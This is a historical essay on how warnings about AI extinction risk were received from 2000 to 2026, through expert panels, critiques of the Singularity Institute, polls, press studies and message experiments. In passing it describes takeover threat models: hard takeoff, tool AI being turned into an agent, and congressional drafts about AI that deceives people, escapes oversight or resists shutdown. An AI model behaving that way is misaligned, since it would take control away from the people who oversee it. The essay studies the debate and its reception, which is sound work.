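This is a much better account of public disbelief than the future shock levels, because it rests on research and does not assume that doubters are frightened. But few of the studies concerned AI or extinction, so applying them took some guesswork. The biases can also lead people to overestimate risks. Films make robot uprisings very easy to recall, which should make them seem more likely than they are. Advocates of the AI argument also told many vivid stories about an AI taking over the world, and such stories persuade people partly through details that make them less probable.

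Yudkowsky saw that his chapter might be misused, and warned that people who learn about biases often use them to dismiss arguments they dislike. He advised anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to first show where the opponent's facts are wrong. If he had followed that advice in 2001, he would have had to answer critics such as Halevy on whether the problem was remote.

Neither chapter tried to start a public movement. Yudkowsky still preferred remedies that one group could carry out alone to those that required persuading a majority. But the shorter version reached the leading textbook in the field, which the treatise never had. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, summarizes the AI chapter in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. Norvig had met these ideas in person when he spoke at the 2007 summit, so it is hard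 to say how much the chapter's clarity contributed to its inclusion.

Introductions to the argument kept getting shorter. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013) made the case to readers of a popular philosophy journal in seven pages. By then, anyone making the argument also had to contend with a panel of AI researchers that had met in 2008 and 2009 to consider such worries.

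## 2009–2012: Expert reassurance and the charge of arrogance

Until 2008, AI researchers who doubted the warnings mostly answered them one at a time, in interviews and emails. That year Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. He appointed a panel to study the long-term future of AI, including the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

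### The panel at Asilomar

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Horvitz included nobody who had spent the decade warning the public about AI, much as Hofstadter had left the sceptics out of his symposium in 2000, so each panel's agreement partly reflects who chose its members.

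The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and many of them met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of moving genes between organisms, and the chairs wanted people to notice the parallel.

That August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that had studied these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

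But the chairs didn't give that explanation. They came closest when they remarked that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The chairs had hoped for a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists'. They called this one interim, but AAAI's page on the panel lists no later report.

Some panelists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely the different kinds were. This was sensible, but it fits badly with the plan for outreach, because it's hard to be confident that something is unlikely before defining it.

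The chairs traced popular hopes to Kurzweil and popular fears to novels and films about robots that escape control. They did not name Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, or discuss the argument that most needed an answer, which was that a machine could be dangerous because it pursued a harmless-sounding goal too well. They did recommend research on how to verify what complex systems will do, which would help with this problem.

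The panelists were more worried about the near future. They discussed computer viruses that could learn about individuals and secretly act against them, who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and machines that seem to care about people but feel nothing. Researchers could start work on any of these problems the next day, which is what Colvin had told Congress about nanoparticles.

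Outside warnings helped prompt the panel. When Horvitz commissioned the study, he cited Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, Asimov's laws and popular films as reasons for it. He also told a reporter that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because the "technorati" and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. The warnings seem to have reached him mainly through Kurzweil and films. Neither the study's terms of reference nor the chairs' report mentions the Singularity Institute, which had spent eight years on the subject.

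### The front page

The panelists presented their work at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July, according to IJCAI's programme (2009). Ten days later, before the chairs' report came out, John Markoff covered the panel in The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The story began with computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by AI and debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. The words "Servant now, master later?" appeared in the caption to a photograph of a robot that could plug itself into the wall.

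Further down, Markoff reported that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about crime, jobs and robots that kill. The article was accurate, but someone who read only the headline and the caption would have thought the experts feared what they had dismissed. Strudelkugel's Slashdot post, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, passed on the article's opening and drew 652 comments.

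Strudelkugel's "money quote" was a remark by Horvitz comparing the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Horvitz was probably thinking of Kurzweil, but readers could not tell that some people warning about AI rejected Kurzweil's version of events. In Scientific American, an interviewer recalls that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

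In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) wrote that the *Times* story read a bit like bad science fiction. He had talked to David McAllester, who had chaired the panel's group on pace and control, which reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. McAllester expected one. He thought computers might out-think people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually, through an "AI Chain Reaction" of self-improvement. Fortnow disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways no machine can. "Overall skepticism" may still be a fair summary of the panel's 25 opinions, but the public could not have guessed from it how widely the panel disagreed.

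Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told Markoff that scientists should engage the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He came away wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data companies were collecting.

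In the short run, the panel gave doubters a good authority to cite. A 2012 book about the singularity reprinted the report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a comment assuring readers that "No one need cry in the wilderness for help on this". Many researchers needed no reassurance. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried" and mentioned that he had spent many months working hard on an AI algorithm.

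In the long run, the panel probably did more to make the subject respectable. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that much more ambitious project back to the panel. Young researchers who wanted to ask about loss of control could now point out that the president of AAAI had already done so.

Researchers also became more worried, though the panel may have had little to do with it. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panelists had found the warnings "too alarmist" and that the warnings had come from outside the field. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. In 2005 Thrun's car had crossed the desert nearly blind. Selman did not mention better explanations of the danger as a reason for the change.

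### Goertzel looks for the argument

People who had followed the subject for years had their own theories about why so few experts were convinced. Ben Goertzel, an especially well-informed critic, had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute and still advised it. The institute had also helped fund his AI project in 2008.

In October 2010, after its supporters filled the comments on his blog with pleas to stop, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, examined the belief behind them. This was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and could not find "a clear logical argument" for this anywhere. So he put one together from things he had heard and read:

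1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into disregarding us.
3. Once an AGI is clever enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff will probably go badly unless it starts from a provably safe design.

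He found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. Human values had changed many times, and he thought they were fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because a proof needs a precise definition of safety and nobody had one.

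Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he complained that the institute's supporters had shown only that this could happen, when they needed to show that it probably would. He preferred to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to study how they behaved before deciding whether to go on.

Goertzel was a little hard on the institute, since Yudkowsky had defended parts of this argument in his 2008 chapter and Omohundro had done so in his talk. But neither took the claims in order and estimated how likely each one was. Goertzel's four steps are easier to follow than most of what the institute had published in ten years, which suggests he understood the idea well but had not been persuaded.

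In 2012 the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in public. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with the points on which they agreed. A reader commented that it was strange that people couldn't find the argument, which seemed "simple and direct", and that anyone who already believed in a singularity and a hard takeoff should find it impossible to refute. Goertzel did not already believe in a hard takeoff, and the reader did not explain why he should.

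### Karnofsky and Tallinn

Holden Karnofsky, an outsider with no AI project to defend, had co-founded GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors. Readers kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell evidently took the danger of AI seriously but did not trust the people who were warning about it. In a June post, GiveWell (2010) called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and added that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but advised against seeing the institute as a strong opportunity for donors.

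On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by telephone with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. The conversation continued by email for six weeks, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the transcript.

Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone looking for a cure for a terminal illness or trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so different from the one imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky thought that designing safety measures so early was like trying to design Facebook before anyone had built a computer.

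Most of the emails concern an idea that Karnofsky explained with Google Maps. The program works out the best route and shows it to you, but it doesn't drive your car. He thought an AGI could work the same way:

- A "tool" calculates which action would best achieve a goal, then displays the result for a person to consider.
- An "agent" makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

He expected the first AGI to be a tool, because nearly all software was. A tool would have no wishes of its own and no reason to deceive anyone, and it could help people solve the remaining safety problems. The institute's designs for a friendly agent would then be useless.

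Tallinn answered that somebody could turn such a tool into an agent by adding a trivial program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried that action out. He added that competing groups would be under pressure to make their systems more powerful, and that a developer looking for talented programmers would be tempted to let the system improve itself. Karnofsky thought people would avoid doing this if it was unsafe, partly because they would have read arguments like the institute's.

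By 24 June they had found where they differed. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's view required several things to go right together, and he put the probability of that at less than ten per cent, and probably less than one per cent. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. After exchanging thousands of words, they understood each other fairly well, but neither had changed his mind on the main point.

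The first very capable general systems mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then connected these systems to other software and let them act on their own. Tallinn had been right that this would be tempting, because agents are useful.

Karnofsky wrote in an email that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the details or he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. The second condition shows why the AAAI panel mattered. Most people have far less time than Karnofsky did to study the details, so they rely on experts, and the experts had recently announced that they were comfortable.

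### The critique of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He repeated the argument about tools and added a second objection. If the institute finished a design for a friendly AGI and somebody switched it on, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

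This is a good objection, but it is also an argument for worrying about AGI. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had always considered friendly AI extremely hard and had spent much of its effort showing people why their first twenty solutions would fail.

Karnofsky also counted the institute's failure to produce clear, concise and compelling arguments as evidence against its general competence, since one of its main purposes was to make people aware of the danger. People had referred him to a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as the clearest statement of the basics. Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned an AI that only answers questions, but dismissed the idea by citing another paper, in which such an AI was assumed to be an agent in a box. A newcomer might not have noticed that assumption, but it was the step in the argument that Karnofsky cared about most.

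Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", which fully conceded the point about communication. In his public reply, he said that writing out hundreds of arguments and answers to objections takes a lot of money and time. He also thought the cause was unusually hard to explain because it was difficult to picture and reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion.

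Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* addressed only the question of tool AI. According to Muehlhauser's summary, Yudkowsky argued that a tool could also cause havoc in hidden ways, so people would need experts in AI safety whichever kind of AI they built. The institute existed to train such experts and was not committed to one design. Karnofsky pointed out that this made its mission broader and therefore harder for a donor to check, so he wanted stronger evidence that the staff were exceptional.

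### What people meant by arrogance

In January 2012, four months before the critique, Muehlhauser raised the issue of arrogance himself on LessWrong. Some readers had thought he was boasting in an essay about what studying rationality had done for him. He admitted that the institute seemed too arrogant and perhaps was, and he asked for the most egregious examples. He also asked whether there were subjects on which it wasn't arrogant enough.

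The answers, like Goertzel's and Karnofsky's complaints, came from people who already knew the institute well, many of whom liked it. They show how some listeners felt, but not how many felt that way. There is no record of people who heard the argument once, found the speaker insufferable and gave it no further thought.

The most common complaint was that the institute claimed a great deal and published little. A friend told Muehlhauser that mathematicians, and even undergraduates at Caltech, demonstrate their ability through results rather than praising themselves. The friend had waited to donate because Yudkowsky claimed world-class mathematical ability but had no technical papers to support the claim, which made the friend suspect that Yudkowsky didn't know what real mathematicians can do. Another reader had heard that the staff had thirty or forty publishable papers on decision theory,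 and wondered why nobody had seen them.

Others looked for the place where Yudkowsky had claimed world-class ability and couldn't find it. Several remembered him saying that he wished he were better at mathematics. The story may have grown as people repeated it, but it had already led at least one donor to withhold money from the institute for a while. Readers could have judged his ability directly if he had published some theorems.

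Muehlhauser defended the institute by saying that research needed a few million dollars a year and unusual mathematicians. The institute had neither, so it had spent its time building a community. He left academic publishing largely to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had the reputation for it. This division of labour was reasonable, though odd for an organisation that called itself a research institute. He also pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

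In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser describes new mathematical work from a November 2012 workshop, and Yudkowsky plans to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as fast as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Outsiders could then try the problems themselves.

A second complaint was about self-taught people who told experts they were wrong. Yudkowsky's best-known writing by then was the Sequences, a long series of online essays on how to think clearly, and some admirers credited him with solving old problems in philosophy. One critic on LessWrong replied that philosophers who worked on those problems weren't impressed. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball wouldn't prove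 that someone could play it.

His sharper criticism was that the institute, when an audience rejected its argument, too often decided that the audience was not rational enough to follow it instead of improving the argument. He thought this would stop the institute from learning from its critics. Yudkowsky had used the future shock levels in a similar way ten years earlier, when he interpreted disagreement as fear.

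But experts in AI were not necessarily experts on this question. Tallinn found that the AI developers he talked to often hadn't thought about it, and those who had could often trace their interest to the institute. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks evidently thought Yudkowsky's manner was a problem too, but had listened to him anyway.

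In another of Muehlhauser's public dialogues, Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, gave a more deflating explanation. He said that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach but had not bothered to criticise it. If he was right, the institute could not infer from their silence that its arguments were unanswerable, or that the researchers had weighed them carefully. The dialogues helped by getting at least two of these researchers to write down their objections. Muehlhauser also admitted that the institute's staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

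One reader thought it arrogant to say that a donation to the institute did more good than any other, especially when the institute said so itself. Donors had to accept, mostly on the institute's word, that AGI and Friendly AI were possible, that this group could affect the outcome, and that more money would help it do so, whereas a charity that fights malaria could show them its results.

Some supporters answered that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a gift. The arithmetic is simple:

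one in a million × 7 billion lives = 7,000 lives

Anyone can win an argument that relies on a tiny chance and huge stakes by naming larger stakes, so Karnofsky rejected this kind of argument, calling it "Pascal's Mugging". The institute's leaders rejected it too. They argued that the danger was likely and that their work had a real chance of reducing it, so critics were unfair to attribute the tiny-chance argument to them.

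Even so, a charity can work on a supremely important cause and not be a good investment. Karnofsky noted that somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for the year. He took this as a serious failure of hiring or financial control, and suggested that donors who cared about human extinction save their money for better organisations.

The institute responded by becoming more open. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser says he called for questions within hours of his appointment. As an intern, he had spent more than a hundred hours helping to write the institute's first strategic plan, which came about eleven years after its founding. Karnofsky welcomed the plan and the new monthly progress reports but still found few goals in them by which a donor could tell whether the institute had failed.

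Tone is the hardest part to establish, because so much of it depended on people the institute did not employ. Goertzel quoted a commenter who told him that going ahead with an AGI without being completely sure of its safety was "committing the Holocaust". He thought this person was probably not affiliated with the institute, but plenty of others had hoped in milder words that his project would fail. His counter-slogan was that people who delayed beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother.

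A thread on LessWrong about Goertzel's post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), shows how a sound argument could come with an insult. One participant argued that a very intelligent AI would cooperate with people because both sides would gain from trade. Others gave the good reply that trading with a weaker partner is worthwhile only if you can't easily turn the partner into something more useful. But one of them also said he was "failing basic reasoning", as any normal human being does by default, and told him to read the Sequences. He thanked them for the criticism, but a professor of AI might have stopped reading.

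A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel thought this manner came across as arrogant because it suggested that the writer had already considered and dismissed every objection. Yudkowsky could sound like that too. In 2003, Hibbard had accused the institute of contempt for the public. One of Muehlhauser's readers remembered a harsh exchange on the SL4 list in 2006 that had created a persistent enemy, which five more minutes of thought might have avoided.

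The Scientific American interviewer found Yudkowsky funny and provocative even when he was annoying. One reader told Muehlhauser that much of the arrogance was deserved, and proposed leaving the immodest statements to Yudkowsky, since everyone expected them from him, while the rest of the staff stayed humble. Another reader objected that this would turn a real person into a mascot, and that followers would resent it when they found out.

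By 2012 Yudkowsky was more careful, at least with Karnofsky. He opened his reply by thanking Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique, and asked for compassion if he had missed the central point. Karnofsky thanked him and Muehlhauser warmly, but he still didn't recommend the institute and still thought its approach to building AGI was more dangerous than the ordinary way of writing software.

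## How far communication explains the reception: polls, press counts and experiments to 2026

The people who complained about the Singularity Institute's arrogance mostly knew it well, so their complaints are a poor guide to what everybody else thought. Polls would be a better guide, but nobody seems to have asked the general public about AGI or superintelligence between 2000 and 2008. Without them, any claim that the public of those years rejected the argument, or quietly believed it, is a guess. The National Science Board, which advises the US government, reviewed American polling on science in 2006. *Chapter 7* of its *Science and Engineering Indicators* had headings for biotechnology, genetically modified food, cloning and nanotechnology, but none for AI.

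### The nearest polls of the 2000s

In 2001 William Bainbridge asked 3,909 online volunteers whether they agreed that new technologies were "threatening to make humans an endangered species", a phrase from the subheading of Joy's article in *Wired*. Fewer than one in ten agreed, according to *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg 2005), which reviewed 20 studies to help science museums plan exhibits. People who volunteer for an online survey about technology probably like technology more than most, so agreement among the general public may have been higher. But no other poll of the period came so close to testing Joy's claim.

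In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie conducted a telephone survey about nanotechnology with a representative sample of 1,536 American adults. Asked which of five risks was the most important to avoid, nearly a third chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices. An arms race came second, and the uncontrollable spread of nano-robots came last. Only 8 per cent had read or talked about *Prey*, the novel that the House Science Committee's staff had cited the year before, and those who had were not significantly more worried than the others. In another national survey that year, 16 per cent agreed that nanotechnology might let self-replicating robots spread out of control.

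So when Sherwood Boehlert opened a congressional hearing by dismissing "gray goo", he was addressing a scenario that few Americans took seriously. Cobb and Macoubrie's question is a rough measure of this, since someone could fear nano-robots and still fear snooping more. Fewer than half of Americans had heard of nanotechnology, and many respondents had only the interviewer's definition to go on. AI was more familiar, at least from films, but there is no reason to think people knew the argument about it any better.

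The same survey contained the closest thing to a message experiment from those years. Cobb gave respondents extra information about either benefits or risks, and their attitudes moved by 10 per cent at most. Dan Kahan of Yale later found, in a survey that the Nanotechnology Project publicised, that people who learned more about nanotechnology tended to adopt whatever view fitted their existing politics and culture. If people responded to AI in the same way, a clearer explanation would have given them better reasons for worry or dismissal, depending on their politics and culture.

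People who worked with technology were much more willing to imagine losing control of it. *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reported a survey of 742 people for Pew and Elon University, which included selected experts and colleagues whom those experts brought in. One scenario, which appears in Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006), described a 2020 in which software agents and automated control had removed people so completely from activities such as surveillance and security that technology created dangers nobody recognised until it was "impossible to reverse them".

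Forty-two per cent agreed. Pew's press release, which Lovink (2006) forwarded to a mailing list, listed this among the survey's major surprises and called the 42 per cent a "significant majority". Lee Rainie described the result more soberly in InternetNews' *Internet Visionaries* as "a very split verdict".

In their written answers, respondents were thinking of very different things. Fred Baker, chairman of the Internet Society's board, thought no computer would be completely out of control until one could stop people from pulling its plug. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and complained that it was always around 20 years away. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, called it the greatest challenge of the early twenty-first century, but he meant surveillance. Henry Potts of University College London did not fear robots that looked like Arnold Schwarzenegger,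 but he pointed out that trading software had already affected stock markets in ways nobody had planned.

The 42 per cent therefore doesn't measure the share of experts who believed in AGI risk. The sample wasn't random either, and Pew had written the scenario to provoke argument. Even so, the figure is surprisingly high for 2006. Two years before the AAAI panel began its work, a large minority of technically informed people accepted that humans might irreversibly lose control of machines, provided the machines were familiar. The scenario required neither superintelligence nor a machine with strange goals. It is close to the first of the two futures that Joy had quoted, in which people hand over decisions because it is convenient and then can't take them back.

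### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel, later helped measure how often the press raised such worries. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, took over 8,000 paragraphs about AI from more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and mark its tone and any hopes or fears in it.

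The study found 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years of the *Times*, an average of fewer than eight a year. That count may be too high, because it included every mention that at least one of three workers marked. In a check of this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were wrong. A regular reader in 2003 could easily have gone a year without reading about the idea. The keywords most closely tied to AI stories included drones, vacuum cleaners, dolls and nanotechnology in 2000–2004, and "doomsday" in 2010–2015.

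Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and began to rise steeply in late 2009. The share of it about loss of control also grew, and by the end was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

Fast and Horvitz said they didn't know what caused the rise, but they noted that it followed a revival of neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar. That story may have spread the fears that the Asilomar panel had met partly to calm, but one story can't keep coverage growing for seven years. New machines could, because they gave reporters something to write about other than predictions. In that time IBM's Watson beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google put driverless cars on the road.

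A press count measures what editors print, which may not be what readers think. To gauge readers' views more directly, Fast and Horvitz ran a trained classifier over posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site. Fear of losing control grew there too. But Reddit's users were hardly representative of the public, and many presumably read the same news.

### From *Superintelligence* to the polls of 2026

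Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was long and demanding, but Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, judge that it greatly influenced elite opinion about the danger. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. The letter was mild enough for researchers to sign without endorsing an intelligence explosion, which probably helped it attract signatures.

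OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, who had left Google that month because of his fears about AI.

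Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by autumn the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the President's lectern in the European Parliament. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

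No earlier message about the danger had spread so far so fast, yet this one didn't explain how or why an AI might come to kill people. Guterres had to take that on trust, and he presented the warning as the view of the scientists who had built the technology. Fisher and Severini rightly object that he passed over deep disagreements among those scientists, but his mistake shows how much the warning's influence depended on the names attached to it.

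The public reacted much less than officials did. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied search engine queries in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the May statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In polls from 2023 and 2025, about 60 per cent of people said, when asked, that they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a survey of roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

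In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Its title gives the book's conclusion, unlike the title of *Creating Friendly AI*.

By autumn 2026 concern about AI was widespread. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found more critics than enthusiasts in each of five surveys. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly.

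Concern has probably grown, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The 73 per cent can be compared with the 60 per cent from earlier polls, though those polls covered other countries and used other wording. A 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities is a weaker comparison. According to Noah Wilson, who campaigns for public outreach on AI safety, it found that 72 per cent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI. Someone can be somewhat concerned that a future AI could threaten humanity and still hardly ever worry about it, so the same person might have given both answers.

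These polls measure whether people accept a conclusion, not whether they understand the argument for it. A respondent who pictures the Terminator and one who pictures an indifferent machine using up the planet's resources will both tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned. General distrust of AI is even weaker evidence of understanding, because people can dislike AI for its effects on their jobs, children or electricity bills. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both wanted people to follow a chain of reasoning, but no poll has tested whether the public can.

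### Brad Sherman, 2000 to 2026

Sherman has been giving much the same speech for twenty-six years, which makes his case a rough natural experiment. If the speech's reception changed, the cause is probably something other than the speech.

Sherman told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles in June 2005 that engineers were about three decades away from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. He returned to the subject in the House on 28 April 2023. By then, he said in *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023), Congress had "squandered at least 23 years". He wanted the country to spend 10 per cent of its AI research money on preventing and detecting self-awareness, volition and ambition in machines. That was double the share he had asked for in the 2003 nanotechnology bill, and the budget was much larger.

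Sherman's 2005 forecast pointed to danger in about 2035, but five months after ChatGPT appeared he gave a later date, telling the House that the issue would not affect anyone until the second half of the century. Two MIT professors had just explained to members that such a program is rather like a parrot, and Sherman concluded that it had passed the Turing test by cheating, because it could copy from the whole internet.

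Sherman had changed less than his surroundings. In 2000 his staff had feared he would be the only person talking about the topic. In 2023 the professors were there because Speaker Kevin McCarthy had invited the entire House to hear them two days earlier. Sherman, a Democrat, thanked McCarthy, a Republican, and said he didn't often do so. He had the floor for half an hour and spent part of it on Pakistan and Ethiopia. The one colleague who asked him for time used it to congratulate Texas Tech University on its hundredth birthday, and nobody took up his 10 per cent.

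On 14 June 2026, Congressman Brad Sherman spoke at UCLA again. Somebody had advised him not to mention AI, and he told the graduates that he had ignored the same advice in the same room twenty-one years before. In *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Sherman, 2026), he complains that "despite my consistent efforts" nobody has dealt with the threat to human existence. He had introduced a bill to fund research on a system that would watch an AI for ambition and a survival instinct, which he called a small box on top of the big box. He also joked that the six-month pause of 2023 had lasted six minutes.

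Sherman recommended that the graduates look at the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, then told them that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, a self-aware AI would find humanity "annoying and threatening". Sherman had followed the subject for longer than almost any other living politician, but he still explained the risk in terms of annoyance, an idea Yudkowsky had spent a quarter of a century trying to remove from the explanation.

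Four days later he was more precise in writing. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) would have added a "sense of Congress", a statement without legal force, that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to stop AI from developing self-preservation, self-replication or goals of its own. In a second amendment with the same title and date, he proposed widening a definition in the bill to cover AI that might escape human oversight, deceive people to pursue uncontrollable goals, or avoid shutdown.

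The second draft includes "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy", the step he missed in 2007, which someone in his office had evidently learned since. At UCLA that same week, he was still telling people that the most powerful computers didn't seem to care if anyone unplugged them.

It is unclear whether either amendment went any further. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on, and the drafts don't record what it decided about these two.

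The comparison is a bit untidy because Sherman gained seniority and tried new proposals over the years, and one politician is a very small sample. But the core of his message hardly changed, and he kept using his line about the man who would sell humanity to Beelzebub for a stock tip. In 2000 the subject was an embarrassment, and by 2023 the Speaker was arranging briefings on it. Sherman's wording can't have caused that change. He doesn't seem to have gained much from it either, since Congress turned to professors when it finally wanted to hear about AI.

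### Tests of messages

The best way to isolate a message's effect is to give different messages to randomly chosen people at the same time. The largest such test on AI risk examined a complaint made by critics in 2023, including the editors of *Nature*, who urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because they said it drew attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits.

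Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms, so the editors' fear seems mistaken. Whichever headlines they read, participants remained much more worried about present harms. A few words can therefore shift opinion the way a campaigner wants without changing people's priorities.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and said which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs scored highest, followed closely by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. The theme of a message mattered more than its wording.

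This method only ranks messages against each other. A message that ranks last can still affect people, just as some people feared nano-robots in 2004 even though they ranked last among the risks. The test also measured only willingness to act, not belief or understanding.

Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The last reason is the most convincing. The first fits badly with their own search data, because the stories that finally got people looking up AI regulation were about children dying. Parents could imagine those deaths more easily than most people can imagine an extinction.

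Wilson compared explanations more directly by giving each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, which took about three minutes to read. The texts covered expert opinion, how an AI might pursue literal goals and seek resources along the way, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 21 per cent said they were much more concerned.

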